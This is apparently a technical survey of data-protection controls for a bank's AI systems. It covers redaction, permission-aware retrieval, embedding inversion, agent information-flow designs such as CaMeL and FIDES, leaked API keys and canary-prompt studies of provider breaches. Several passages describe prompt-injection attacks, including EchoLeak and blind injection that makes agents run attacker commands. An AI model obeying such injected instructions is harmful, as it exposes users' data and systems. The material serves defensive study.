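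Requiring two judges to agree before the system blocks a call reduces false alarms. In Ge's test, when GPT-4o-mini reviewed only the calls that a smaller model had flagged, the calculated precision on the Chinese data rose to 32.8 per cent, while recall fell to 91.9 per cent. False alarms increase if the system instead blocks whatever any one of several filters flags. *WAInjectBench* (2025) found that the false-positive rate of such a combination was nearly the sum of the individual rates. The combination improves recall more when the filters miss different attacks.

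With precision this low, refusing every flagged request would turn away about five legitimate customers for each attack stopped. The bank could instead respond to alarms more mildly, such as by asking the customer to confirm a refund.

### How long the checks take

Hsu and Berlin timed four personal-data detectors on one graphics processor. Ge timed language-model judges, running the smaller models on a consumer graphics card and GPT-4o-mini over the internet.

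| Check | Median delay | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's detector | 20 ms | Hsu and Berlin |
| Fastino's GLiNER2 | 27 ms | Hsu and Berlin |
| NVIDIA's GLiNER | 77 ms | Hsu and Berlin |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | 174 ms | Hsu and Berlin |
| Qwen3.5-4B as a judge | 482–497 ms | Ge |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 1,023–1,127 ms | Ge |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 2,779–3,001 ms | Ge |

All of these delays are longer than the 4 milliseconds that PayPal measured for access control and routing. Every check also adds its own delay. The bank customer's conversation passes through the gateway twice before she gets an answer, so a judge that takes one second per check would add two seconds in total.

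Much of a judge model's delay comes from generating its answer. When Ge limited Qwen3.5-9B to 10 tokens instead of 50, its median delay fell from 1,981 to 303 milliseconds and its recall barely changed. Omitting a long explanation therefore makes a verdict much faster, although the explanation might help whoever reviews the alarm.

### When redaction damages the task

Masking a correctly detected personal detail can still do harm if the model needs it, as in PayPal's example of an age limit and a masked date. *PII-Bench* (2025) tests whether a system can tell which personal details a question depends on, so that it can mask only the rest. Models can learn to make this distinction fairly well. In *CAPID* (2026), a small Llama model judged relevance correctly 51 per cent of the time before it was trained for the task and 93 per cent afterwards.

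*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested filtering answers rather than prompts. A language model deleted sensitive connections between facts from agents' completed answers and replaced an answer with a refusal only when nothing useful remained. Full disclosures of those connections fell by about 99 per cent. On 204 ordinary tasks, the completion rate fell from 13.6 to 12.0 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance, and refusals rose from 10.4 to 13.3 per cent.

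This is encouraging, but the agents completed so few tasks to begin with that their performance could not have dropped much. The filtering model also had information about what each answer was allowed to reveal, which a gateway usually lacks.

Pseudonymisation avoids some of this damage but depends on putting the original values back correctly. Beskorovainyi had two language models write summaries and letters from documents containing placeholders. The tool correctly restored the original values for at least 99 per cent of placeholders in British English, but for only 94.6 per cent of name placeholders in Russian. The Russian errors arose mainly because surnames change their endings with grammar and the tool produced wrong forms.

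### Text the filter never receives

In these tests, the detector receives every text, but a gateway filter receives only the calls that pass through it. Its overall effect on what reaches the provider is therefore its coverage multiplied by its recall.

Suppose 80 per cent of the bank's model calls use the gateway, card numbers are equally common in calls that bypass it, and the filter's recall is 99 per cent. The filter then stops about 79 per cent (0.80 × 0.99) of the card numbers being sent to the provider. A perfect detector would raise that to 80 per cent, while routing every call through the gateway would raise it to 99 per cent. Neither change would affect the copies in the conversation store and the application's trace.

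## Controlled tests of controls inside retrieval and agent pipelines

Much of the text that a gateway filter never receives is in the retrieval pipeline. Before the bank's assistant can quote a document, software must copy, split and store it, often without contacting a model provider. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested controls on those steps and on what an agent may do after reading text from an outsider.

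### The steps of a retrieval pipeline

Before anyone asks a question, indexing software collects documents, splits them into passages and stores each passage's embedding in a vector database, usually with the passage itself. To answer a question, the pipeline searches the database, removes any passages the user is not allowed to read and assembles the rest into a prompt.

| Step | What can go wrong | Control | Can a gateway inspect it? |
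|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | The pipeline copies a document without its permissions, or copies one that an attacker wrote | Record the owner, source and permitted readers | No |
| Split | A passage loses its document's permissions | Copy the labels to every passage | No |
| Embed | An outside provider receives the text | Redact first, or run the embedding model locally | Only if embedding calls use the gateway |
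| Store | A thief copies the index, or deleted records stay on disk | Restrict access, encrypt, and erase fully | No |
| Search | The best match is a document the user may not read | Make permission a condition of the search | No |
| Filter | A check fails, or removes every useful passage | Check each result again, and fail closed | No |
| Assemble | A passage contains malicious instructions, or loses its label | Keep each passage's source and label | Yes, but only the finished text and any labels the application sends |

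If the bank runs the embedding model and the vector database on its own computers, only the finished prompt reaches the gateway. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that private data can leak at several of these stages and recommends safeguards at each.

### Redaction before indexing

Removing personal data before embedding a document protects every later copy, since the embedding provider, the vector database and the model provider all receive the redacted text. *Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) argues for redacting at this stage because documents often go to outside embedding services and databases before a model generates anything.

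However, redaction can make documents harder to find. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, cites an experiment in which anonymising names and similar details reduced the share of relevant passages found by up to 35 per cent.

In *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026) compared redacting documents before indexing with redacting the finished answers. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents.) They tested six methods at each point, in separate runs, on 800 news articles, emails and court cases. A language model scored how much private information remained, from 0 (none) to 100 (all). The table gives the results for deleting the personal data that Presidio found. Similarity is the overlap in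 wording with a summary of the original document, where 1 means identical.

| Documents | Leakage, redacted before indexing | Leakage, redacted in the answer | Similarity, redacted before indexing | Similarity, redacted in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 8 | 23 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Emails | 31 | 38 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Court cases | 40 | 57 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

Redacting documents before the model summarised them leaked less than redacting the finished summaries, but the similarity scores overstate how much it harmed the summaries. A summary redacted afterwards is the original with a few words missing, so it is almost bound to score highly. A summary written from a redacted document may be just as useful but is worded differently. The test also fetched each document by its label, so it did not measure whether redaction made documents harder to find.

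Bodea and colleagues found less leakage when they replaced personal data with invented details in the finished answers than when they did so in the source documents (11 against 14 for news articles, and 18 against 30 for emails). But redacting only the answers leaves the original text in the index and sends it to the model provider, so it cannot meet the bank's aim of keeping that text from outside companies.

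### Two employees and one salary file

Some documents are useless after redaction. Suppose the bank's staff have an assistant that searches internal documents and puts five passages in each prompt. Only payroll staff may read the salary file, while everyone may read a guide to pay bands. A payroll manager and a branch manager both ask, "What does a senior analyst earn?" The six passages that best match the question come from the salary file, and the next two come from the guide.

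| Permission check | Payroll manager's prompt | Branch manager's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | Five passages from the salary file | Five passages from the salary file |
| After the search | Five passages from the salary file | No passages |
| As part of the search | Five passages from the salary file | Two passages from the pay guide and three less relevant ones |

*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) explains that vector databases are good at finding similar passages but are not designed to decide who may read them. Without a permission check, a branch manager who isn't allowed to see a salary file still gets it if it is the best match for the query.

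Filtering after the search keeps the salaries from the branch manager, but it also leaves her without an answer she was entitled to. The application searches the database, checks each result against the permissions system and passes on only the permitted ones. According to the documentation of OpenFGA, an open-source permissions system, this is the most common approach. It is probably popular because developers can add it without changing the database. The alternative is to find out first which documents the user may read, then search only those.

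*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers it insufficient to filter regulated data only after the search, because a single check then has to keep restricted passages from the model. It combines permission conditions in the search with a second check on the results, and puts the most sensitive documents in a separate index. The bank could put its salary file in such an index. Separate indexes are harder to justify for ordinary documents, because the bank would have to duplicate everything that several groups share.

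### Tests of permission checks

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026), of the software company Red Hat, tested permission checks on 300 documents they had created, divided equally among finance, engineering and legal departments. Users made 300 requests for other departments' documents. Permission checks reduced the share of these requests that returned at least one forbidden passage from 98–100 per cent to zero.

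The test also included 90 requests containing prompt injection. Between 62 and 80 per cent of these retrieved forbidden text without permission checks, and none did with them. The checks worked regardless of a request's wording because the search system applied the user's permissions before the model received anything. The checks added about 19 milliseconds to each search, including 14 to confirm the user's identity with a separate server.

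Filtering after the search remained secure in their tests, but it missed almost all the relevant permitted passages once the collection was large. The search fetched five times as many passages as it needed, and the filter then removed the forbidden ones. This method found all the relevant permitted passages in an index of 100 passages, 10 per cent in an index of 1,000 and 0.2 per cent in an index of 50,000. Users would see an assistant that seemed to know nothing about the subject, and a developer might look for the fault in the model.

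A larger search can compensate, at a cost that Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) estimate in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*. If an index holds *N* passages and the user may read *n* of them, the search has to examine about

*λ* = *N* / *n*

times as many candidates, rounded up. If the branch manager may read 5,000 of 50,000 passages, *λ* is 10, and a search that normally keeps 50 candidates has to keep 500. Even that may be too few for the salary question, because the forbidden passages are concentrated among the best matches.

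A separate index for every role avoids this wasted effort, but it stores a passage ten times if ten roles may read it. Han and colleagues designed a compromise that stays within a storage limit by copying only the groups of passages where copying saves the most search time. When each query came from a single role, the version that is faster to build was 2.2 to 4.2 times as fast as one earlier partitioning method and 8.5 to 32.6 times as fast as another. They found that searching one shared index and filtering the results afterward is more efficient for users who may read most of the collection.

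Published leakage rates are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues cite one experiment in which 86.1 per cent of queries exposed forbidden text when filtering came after the search, whereas Arceo and Narsing recorded no leaks with filtering at the same stage. The two studies may have counted exposure at different points, since forbidden passages leave the database even when a later filter removes them. Liu and colleagues' review also reports that enforcing permissions on each row of the database reduced leakage between customers from 0.2 per cent to zero across 1,000 queries. That starting rate is far below Arceo and Narsing's 98 per cent, but their users were deliberately asking for forbidden documents.

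Permission checks that rely on a language model's judgement are less reliable. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a system that uses a model to judge whether a question and its answer fit the user's role. It was right 85 per cent of the time, and its developers acknowledge that it is not ready for deployment. Liu and colleagues report that a simple fixed filter did better in the same evaluation. If the bank already has a list of who may read a document, it has little reason to use a model for this check.

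### Records of where passages came from

A record of each passage's origin lets the bank check afterwards whether the search was right to return or withhold it. For this purpose, *AGL-1* calls for the record to include the user's identity, the permission decision and a reason code. For the branch manager's question, the record would show that the search excluded version 12 of the salary file because she was not in the payroll group. If the bank later discovered a mistake in that group's membership, it could find every answer that had used the file.

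These records also help against prompt injection. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a document everyone may read can still contain malicious instructions, as an email did in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot. A permission check would allow such a document, but if a label shows that an outsider wrote it, software can restrict what the model does next.

Shared conversations need labels that list several readers. If the two managers ask the assistant their question in a group chat, its answer should use only what both may read. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) proposes determining the audience from the people present rather than from a fixed setting. The salary file would then become unavailable when the branch manager joined the chat, but the payroll manager could still ask about it privately.

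### Facts that leak through answers

Companies sometimes let people query a document collection but not copy it. Liu and colleagues tested whether a filter that blocks copied wording also protects the facts. They used 192 encyclopaedia articles and scientific papers, and removed from each answer any run of eight words that matched the protected source.

Models copied passages of 20 tokens in 64 to 89 per cent of cases under ordinary retrieval, and in none with this filter. But an attacker who asked three questions, adjusting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48 per cent of the hidden facts from one model and 32 per cent from a smaller one. A model that paraphrases a sentence containing a salary still discloses the salary, so the bank needs to keep the file out of the prompt.

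The review also gives reasons to be cautious about other results in this field. Of the 118 papers, 108 reported that their defence improved protection, but only 11 let an attacker adapt over several queries. Only 21 mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or could be reconstructed from the system.

### Recovering text from embeddings

People can't read embeddings directly, but models can be trained to reconstruct text from them, so an index can expose passages it doesn't store. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) cites work from 2020 that recovered 50 to 70 per cent of a sentence's words and work from 2023 that recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly.

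Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested newer commercial embedding models in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* They recovered 47 per cent of short health-related prompts and 25 per cent of general ones from the embeddings of a widely used OpenAI model, ignoring differences in capitalisation and surrounding spaces. For a Mistral model, the figures were 32 and 19 per cent.

All the texts were 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a customer's question but much shorter than most indexed passages. Many health questions start with the same words, which may have made them easier to reconstruct. Elaasar and Lopes showed that a stolen index can reveal what some customers asked, so the bank should restrict access to the embeddings as well as the documents. They did not separately measure the recovery of names or numbers, so their results do not show how often a thief could recover a card number.

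Embeddings can also survive deletion. Many vector databases mark a record as deleted but leave it on disk, because removing it would disrupt the network of links that makes searching fast. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB. Searches no longer returned them, but all 500 embeddings were still in the stored files. The researchers recovered a quarter of the names and almost half of the places in deleted biographies of living people.

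Some of those details could have come from the remaining records, so the researchers examined 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere else. They recovered an identifying detail from nine of them. On real notes from intensive-care units, the same software recovered almost nothing, probably because it had not been trained on medical shorthand.

Their remedy is to encrypt the embeddings and destroy the key when someone asks for deletion. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records, and the attack then recovered no personal data. The protection fails if a copy of the key survives, and Chakraborttii and colleagues found that ordinary deletion in SQLite, a common database, can leave one behind. Encryption also doesn't stop the assistant from quoting a passage to the wrong employee, so it cannot replace permission checks.

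### Separating instructions from untrusted data

Permission checks control which text enters a prompt, but agents also need controls on what that text can cause them to do. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which cannot call tools, extracts values such as dates from untrusted documents. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against a policy.

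A malicious document can give CaMeL a false date, but it cannot add a step to the program CaMeL runs. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft describe a more flexible design called FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data, one showing whether the data is trusted and the other showing who may read it. Anything that combines trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

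Before a tool runs, fixed code checks the labels against a policy. For example, the agent can email a summary of the salary file only to people allowed to read the file. It can make a payment only if no untrusted text influenced the decision.

Under that second rule, an ordinary agent would lose the ability to issue refunds as soon as it read a message from a hotel. FIDES avoids this by storing the message in memory and showing the model a placeholder, which the model can pass to another tool without reading the message. To get a fact from the message, the model can query an isolated model that has no tools and may be limited to yes-or-no answers. Such an answer leaves almost no room for malicious instructions, although a dishonest hotel might still cause it to be wrong.

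### Security and task completion in AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged, and the percentage of tasks completed without an attack. The last column is the simple average of the four settings.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
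|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack, even with the ordinary agent. Under the same checks, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent, but 34 points fewer than an agent with no protection.

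A better model can reduce that loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent rose to 16 points, and its completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 per cent, because o1 was better at using placeholders. Other failures were by design, since many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

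The security result also depended on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A bank would have to label fields without knowing which ones future attacks will use, and if it labelled a field as trusted by mistake, the policy would allow instructions hidden there. FIDES cannot prevent every kind of leak, because an observer may learn something from which tools the agent calls. It also does not stop a malicious email from distorting its own summary.

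### Newer designs for agents

Later designs apply similar checks to newer models and to groups of agents. *AgentCap* (2026) gives an agent a signed permit for each tool call, limited to a particular action, resource, purpose, period and budget. An agent can pass part of its authority to another agent but cannot grant authority it lacks. In tests with GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another benchmark of attacks through tool results.

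An agent that refuses every tool call would also record no successful attacks, so the effect on legitimate work matters as much. In a separate set of controlled scenarios, *AgentCap* blocked every unauthorised action and allowed every legitimate one. For the bank, a permit could allow one refund of up to £200 to one account within ten minutes.

*MAS-Guard*, by Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) at Oracle, makes a different trade-off. It uses fixed rules to limit which agents may communicate, and language models to judge messages and tool calls. It can allow an action, block it, ask the user to confirm it, or advise the agent to reconsider. Across six benchmarks and three agent models, it reduced the rate of successful attacks by 72 to 86 per cent while roughly maintaining performance on ordinary tasks. A bank might accept that level of protection for an assistant that drafts letters, but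 an agent that can move money also needs fixed checks.

*MAS-Guard* also covers agents run by outside companies. It cannot inspect their internal steps, so it checks only the messages they exchange with other agents. The bank would have the same limited information about such an agent as a gateway has about an application.

### Wrong permissions and stale indexes

Permission-aware search can only enforce the permissions it receives, even if they are wrong. If someone mistakenly shared the salary file with all staff years ago, employees may never have come across it in its folder, but the assistant would find it the first time somebody asked about pay. The bank should therefore review permissions before it indexes a collection. Liu and colleagues report that some retrieval defences remained vulnerable when researchers randomly corrupted 5 to 10 per cent of the document labels.

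Correct permissions can also go out of date. If the bank copies permissions into its index at 2 a.m. each night, an employee who leaves the payroll team at 9 a.m. can query the salary file for another 17 hours. Storing permissions with every passage slows updates, because a change to one long manual may affect hundreds of entries. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) recommend keeping documents, embeddings and permissions in one database so they change together. In their tests with 50,000 documents, this eliminated the period when separate stores disagreed. The bank would still have to import changes promptly from the systems where staff manage the original files.

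Databases of customer records need finer rules than document collections. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates access checks for the person or company in question, the type of data, and each field. It recommends checking access before the system shows a list of matching names to choose from, because the list can reveal that someone is a customer.

### The work of writing policies and the case for central control

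For *MAS-Guard*, the researchers used an AI coding tool to draft the policies from each benchmark's documentation and sample cases. A bank could save time in the same way, but its staff would need to check the drafts against rules that may exist only in contracts or as employees' unwritten knowledge.

Baracaldo uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for a shortcut in which developers write the policy into the prompt and rely on the model to obey. They can do this for any rule they can express in English, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. She says the approach is popular because it is easy to set up. A team with a deadline may well choose it over labelling every document and tool.

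Uneven adoption is therefore the main argument for central control. If each of the bank's forty teams has a 95 per cent chance of implementing permission checks correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all forty succeed is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%.

On average, two teams would get it wrong, and an employee who wanted the salary file would need to find only one of those two teams' applications.

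Controls can be centralized outside the model gateway. Arceo and Narsing compared permission checks called by each application with checks on a central server that also ran the searches and tools. Neither arrangement leaked any documents in the test. But the first was secure only if every application called the checked search. A faulty or compromised application could call an unchecked one, which the central server prevented.

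It also added about three seconds to each answer and handled roughly half as many requests at busy times. The bank could avoid some of this slowdown by centralising only document search and the tools that move money, leaving the rest of each application to its team. Even then, the central service would depend on each application identifying the right user and on the owners of each document collection keeping its permissions correct.

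## Traffic outside the gateway's view or control: surveys, scans and planted secrets

A bank's gateway records only the model calls that pass through it, so its records cannot show what share of the bank's calls it filters. In 2025 and 2026, most of the evidence about calls that bypass gateways came from surveys, scans of public code and servers, and fake credentials that researchers left for thieves to find.

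### Routes around a production gateway

Even if all forty of the bank's production applications use the gateway, customers' text can still reach a model from a developer's notebook, which needs only a provider key and some exported conversations. Developers often turn these notebooks into evaluation jobs, which run saved questions through a new model to compare its answers with the old model's. If a team schedules such a job to run every night, the job may well keep the notebook's key. A fine-tuning job, which trains a provider's model further on the bank's examples, can upload thousands of conversations in one file.

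These jobs need test data, and production is the quickest source of realistic questions. If a developer copies the customer's message, card number included, into a test set, the number can outlast the original conversation, and it goes to a provider again whenever someone tries a new model.

Coding assistants read files in a developer's project and send parts of them to a model. If the project folder contains that test set or a configuration file with a key in it, the assistant can send those too. Some developers instead run an open model on their own machine, in which case no provider receives the text, but the gateway doesn't filter or record it either.

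The bank may also buy software that uses a model. If the vendor of its complaints system adds a button that summarises a case, the vendor's servers call the model, and the traffic doesn't pass through the bank's gateway. Any employee can also paste a complaint into a consumer chatbot.

### Surveys of unapproved AI use

Security companies call AI use that an employer has not approved "shadow AI". Darktrace, which sells security monitoring, reports in *5 ways AI is changing traditional security models according to modern CISOs* that 76 per cent of organisations consider it a problem. The figure measures concern, not how much shadow AI is used, so a company with one worrying incident could give the same answer as one where everybody pastes customer records into chatbots.

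SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), a commentary on keeping inventories of AI systems, cites a survey in which 21.1 per cent of organisations did not know whether employees were building agents with unapproved tools. In the same survey, 88.4 per cent had had at least one security incident involving an agent in the past year. By contrast, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* cites a 2025 IBM report in which 13 per cent of organisations reported an AI-related breach. Agents became more common between the two surveys, but much of the gap is probably because one survey counted "incidents" and the other counted "breaches".

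IBM also found that 97 per cent of the organisations with a breach lacked proper access controls for AI. That doesn't show that the missing controls caused the breaches, because the percentage could be nearly as high among organisations that had no breach.

Cyberhaven, which sells software for preventing data leaks, reports that 39.7 per cent of staff interactions with AI tools involve sensitive data. The most common kinds are research materials (10.7 per cent), source code (8.3 per cent) and personnel data (6.2 per cent). TechRadar's *I’m a cybersecurity professional, here’s why I’m preparing for an AI data* cites the security company Harmonic's finding that 45.4 per cent of companies' sensitive submissions to AI applications came from personal accounts. Multiplying the two figures would not reliably give the share of all interactions that send sensitive data through personal accounts, because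 the vendors counted different activity and may define sensitive data differently.

The same article cites a figure from Varonis, another security vendor, that 99 per cent of organisations have sensitive data exposed to AI tools. Because the figure covers almost every organisation, it is of little help to a bank estimating its own traffic.

These vendors all sell remedies for the problem they measure, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. The larger problem is that each method misses some use. A manager who answers a survey can report only the use she knows about. Monitoring software can record use that staff wouldn't admit to, but only on the devices and accounts it covers, so it misses an employee who photographs a screen with her own phone.

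The apps themselves may store the text insecurely. In 2025 Cybernews researchers found an open server belonging to Vyro AI, which makes the consumer apps ImagineArt, Chatly and Chatbotx. The server exposed 116 gigabytes of live production and development logs, including users' prompts and login tokens, according to Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data*. Search engines for internet-connected devices had listed the server about two months earlier. If a bank employee had pasted a complaint into one of these apps, the bank would have had no record of which customer's details were on that server.

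### Provider keys in public code

Most of the developers' routes depend on a provider key, and scans of public code give some idea of how often keys leak. GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection software, counted more than 23.7 million passwords, keys and similar secrets that appeared on public GitHub in 2024, according to The Hacker News. The total covers every kind of service, so AI provider keys are only part of it. Repositories that used Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, leaked secrets 40 per cent more often. The assistant may have caused some of this, but projects that adopt one may also be newer or more rushed.

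Wiz, a cloud security company, searched the GitHub accounts of the firms on the *Forbes* list of 50 leading private AI companies, including deleted copies of projects and employees' own repositories. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports that 65 per cent had leaked verified secrets. Wiz presumably excluded the firms that did not appear to use GitHub, since 65 per cent of 50 is not a whole number. One leaked token gave access to about a thousand private models. A company with no public repositories and 14 listed members had leaked something, while one with 60 public repositories had not. About half of Wiz's warnings went unanswered or never arrived.

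Scans like these can't reach private repositories, chat messages or notebooks on a laptop, so they undercount exposed keys. They may also count keys their owners have already revoked.

Thieves quickly use the keys they find. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a small network of honeypots, decoy computers that record what intruders do. The decoys offered files of fake AWS credentials that raised an alarm when anyone used them. Over six days in August and September 2026, one operator working from six rented Google machines took 53 of them. Within ten seconds of each theft, the operator tried the credentials on the cheapest text model in Amazon Bedrock.

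The operator's script requested files from the decoys by name, including the settings files of the coding assistants Claude Code, Cursor and Aider. Other thieves get the keys from the developer's own editor. The Hacker News' *Prompt Poaching* reports that in June 2026 researchers found at least 15 plugins for JetBrains programming tools that posed as coding assistants and could steal provider keys.

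A warning to the owner may not stop abuse of a leaked key. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* describes a 2024 experiment in which the security company Permiso deliberately published an AWS key on GitHub. AWS notified Permiso the same day, but strangers had begun trying the key within minutes. About 40 days later they ran more than 75,000 prompts through it in two days, mostly for a sexual role-play service. An attentive owner would have cancelled the key, but Permiso left it active on purpose. A bank may have more to fear from data theft than from the bill, since a key with read permission could also let a thief download stored conversations.

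### Self-hosted models and AI software

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that 90 per cent of cloud environments run self-hosted AI software and 63 per cent run self-hosted models. These are shares of environments, not traffic, so a forgotten test server counts as much as a system that answers every customer. They also exclude laptops and office machines.

In January 2026, internet scans by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable computers running Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own hardware, according to The Hacker News' *LLM Security*. The computers were in 130 countries and included home connections as well as cloud servers. Many may have no connection to any company, and the scans would not find models behind a company's firewall.

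Exposed servers of this kind attract attackers. Wiz spent 90 days recording attacks on decoys that imitated common AI software, including vector databases, agent frameworks and LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. Some attackers exploited flaws in the gateway. Others used what Wiz calls blind prompt injection, which works even if the attacker can't read the agent's answer. The prompt tells the agent to run a command that contacts the attacker's server, and the contact confirms that the command ran. Wiz did not capture the wording of these prompts, so it reconstructed it from the commands that ran. Attackers who succeeded installed software that mined cryptocurrency.

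The intruders also knew the software well. On LiteLLM, they read the gateway's master key from the running program's memory because no file on the disk contained it. A gateway that a developer set up for an experiment and forgot may hold keys for every provider the team has tried, and Wiz notes that most AI tools come without a login requirement.

GreyNoise, a company that studies internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88 per cent, in eleven days, so the total is a poor guide to the number of attackers. These two addresses sent harmless messages such as "hi" to more than 73 model endpoints, apparently looking for misconfigured proxies that would give free access to commercial models. The decoys also cannot show how many real servers an attacker has entered, because researchers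 build them for attackers to find.

### Closing the routes

No single measure covers all of these routes:

| Route | What closes it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook with a direct key | Withdraw provider keys and issue short-lived gateway credentials | A personal account or a reseller; the data already in the notebook |
| Evaluation and fine-tuning jobs | Run them through the gateway, on servers that cannot reach a provider directly | File uploads that the filter does not inspect |
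| Test sets copied from production | Generate the data, or mask it before export | Values that the detector missed |
| Coding assistants | Connect them to the gateway and keep keys and customer data out of project folders | Malicious plugins; files that someone adds later |
| Locally hosted models | Keep an inventory, require a login and block access from the internet | Models on laptops; text that no central filter checks |
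| Models in bought software | Contract terms, or turning the feature off | The vendor's own choice of model provider |
| Consumer chatbots | Provide an approved alternative and block the rest on company devices | Personal phones |

The bank should probably start with the keys. If the gateway brokers credentials, as PayPal's does, developers need only gateway credentials, though thieves can steal those too. A short lifetime protects a credential found in an old repository, but not one that a thief tries at once. A thief who takes ten seconds to try a one-hour credential can still use it for 99.7 per cent of its life. The gateway could also refuse credentials used from outside the bank's network, which would have stopped the rented Google machines.

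A developer can still open an account with his own payment card after the bank withdraws its keys, so the bank also has to block outbound connections to model providers. A blocklist will always miss some providers, particularly small resellers. Servers that run scheduled jobs can follow the stricter rule that Saltzer and Schroeder preferred and connect only to approved destinations, with the gateway as the only one that offers a model. Laptops are harder to restrict this way because developers need access to so much of the public internet.

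The bank can also isolate the development network from its other systems. In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* (2026), Jaushin Lee, head of the network-security company Zentera Systems, argues that isolation reduces risk more per dollar than monitoring AI tools does, because it limits the damage regardless of which tool a developer uses. Lee's company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Lee also concedes that isolation takes longer to plan and that a company facing an audit may need monitoring first. Lee says that most supply-chain incidents still involve ordinary developer workflows and public package repositories. In one campaign, attackers noticed which non-existent packages AI models tend to recommend, then published malicious packages under those names. A model gateway would not stop a developer from installing one, because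 it doesn't inspect package downloads.

A ban without an alternative encourages people to get around it. A development gateway, like the one PayPal's developers use, gives developers an approved way to try new models. But it does not remove text already in a notebook, and its filter may skip files uploaded for fine-tuning.

Removing real card numbers from the test data deals with the problem earlier, because none can then leak by any route. Masking removes only the numbers that the detector finds. If a test set starts with 5,000 card numbers and the detector finds 99 per cent of them, about 50 remain, and every test run sends them out again. Synthetic data avoids this but tends to be tidier than real messages, so developers should add typing errors and odd spacing to it.

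Self-hosting a model removes the provider from the chain. Lee calls it a false comfort to assume that this solves the security problem, because the company's own staff then have to do the work the provider did. The attacks on Wiz's decoys indicate some of what that work includes.

### Secrets planted in two million prompts

The bank loses control of a request once it reaches the provider, even if the request follows every rule. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, reports planting secrets in two million prompts to find out what happens next. The paper reports three breached providers, prompt theft and companies that ignored customers' retention settings.

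Many of the companies in the experiment were inference providers, which run models that others may have developed. Customers often reach them through a router such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many providers. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that between July and November 2026, the researchers put unique web links and credentials into prompts for widely used AI services. The credentials included working AWS keys for empty accounts that logged every attempt to use them. Each secret went into only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, a summary of Ars Technica's article on the experiment. If anyone used a secret, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from, which route the prompt had taken and which privacy setting it had carried.

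Dragos also mapped the routes the requests took. Each request contained the address of an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time of the fetch. Slightly malformed requests revealed more, because each router's error message included the one it had received from the next company along the route. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

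### Breached providers

Attackers were stealing prompts from at least three hosting providers, starting in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, Dragos had sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The attacker took every one, including some in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests where they entered the provider's system. The thefts are consistent with this, but no provider has publicly confirmed it.

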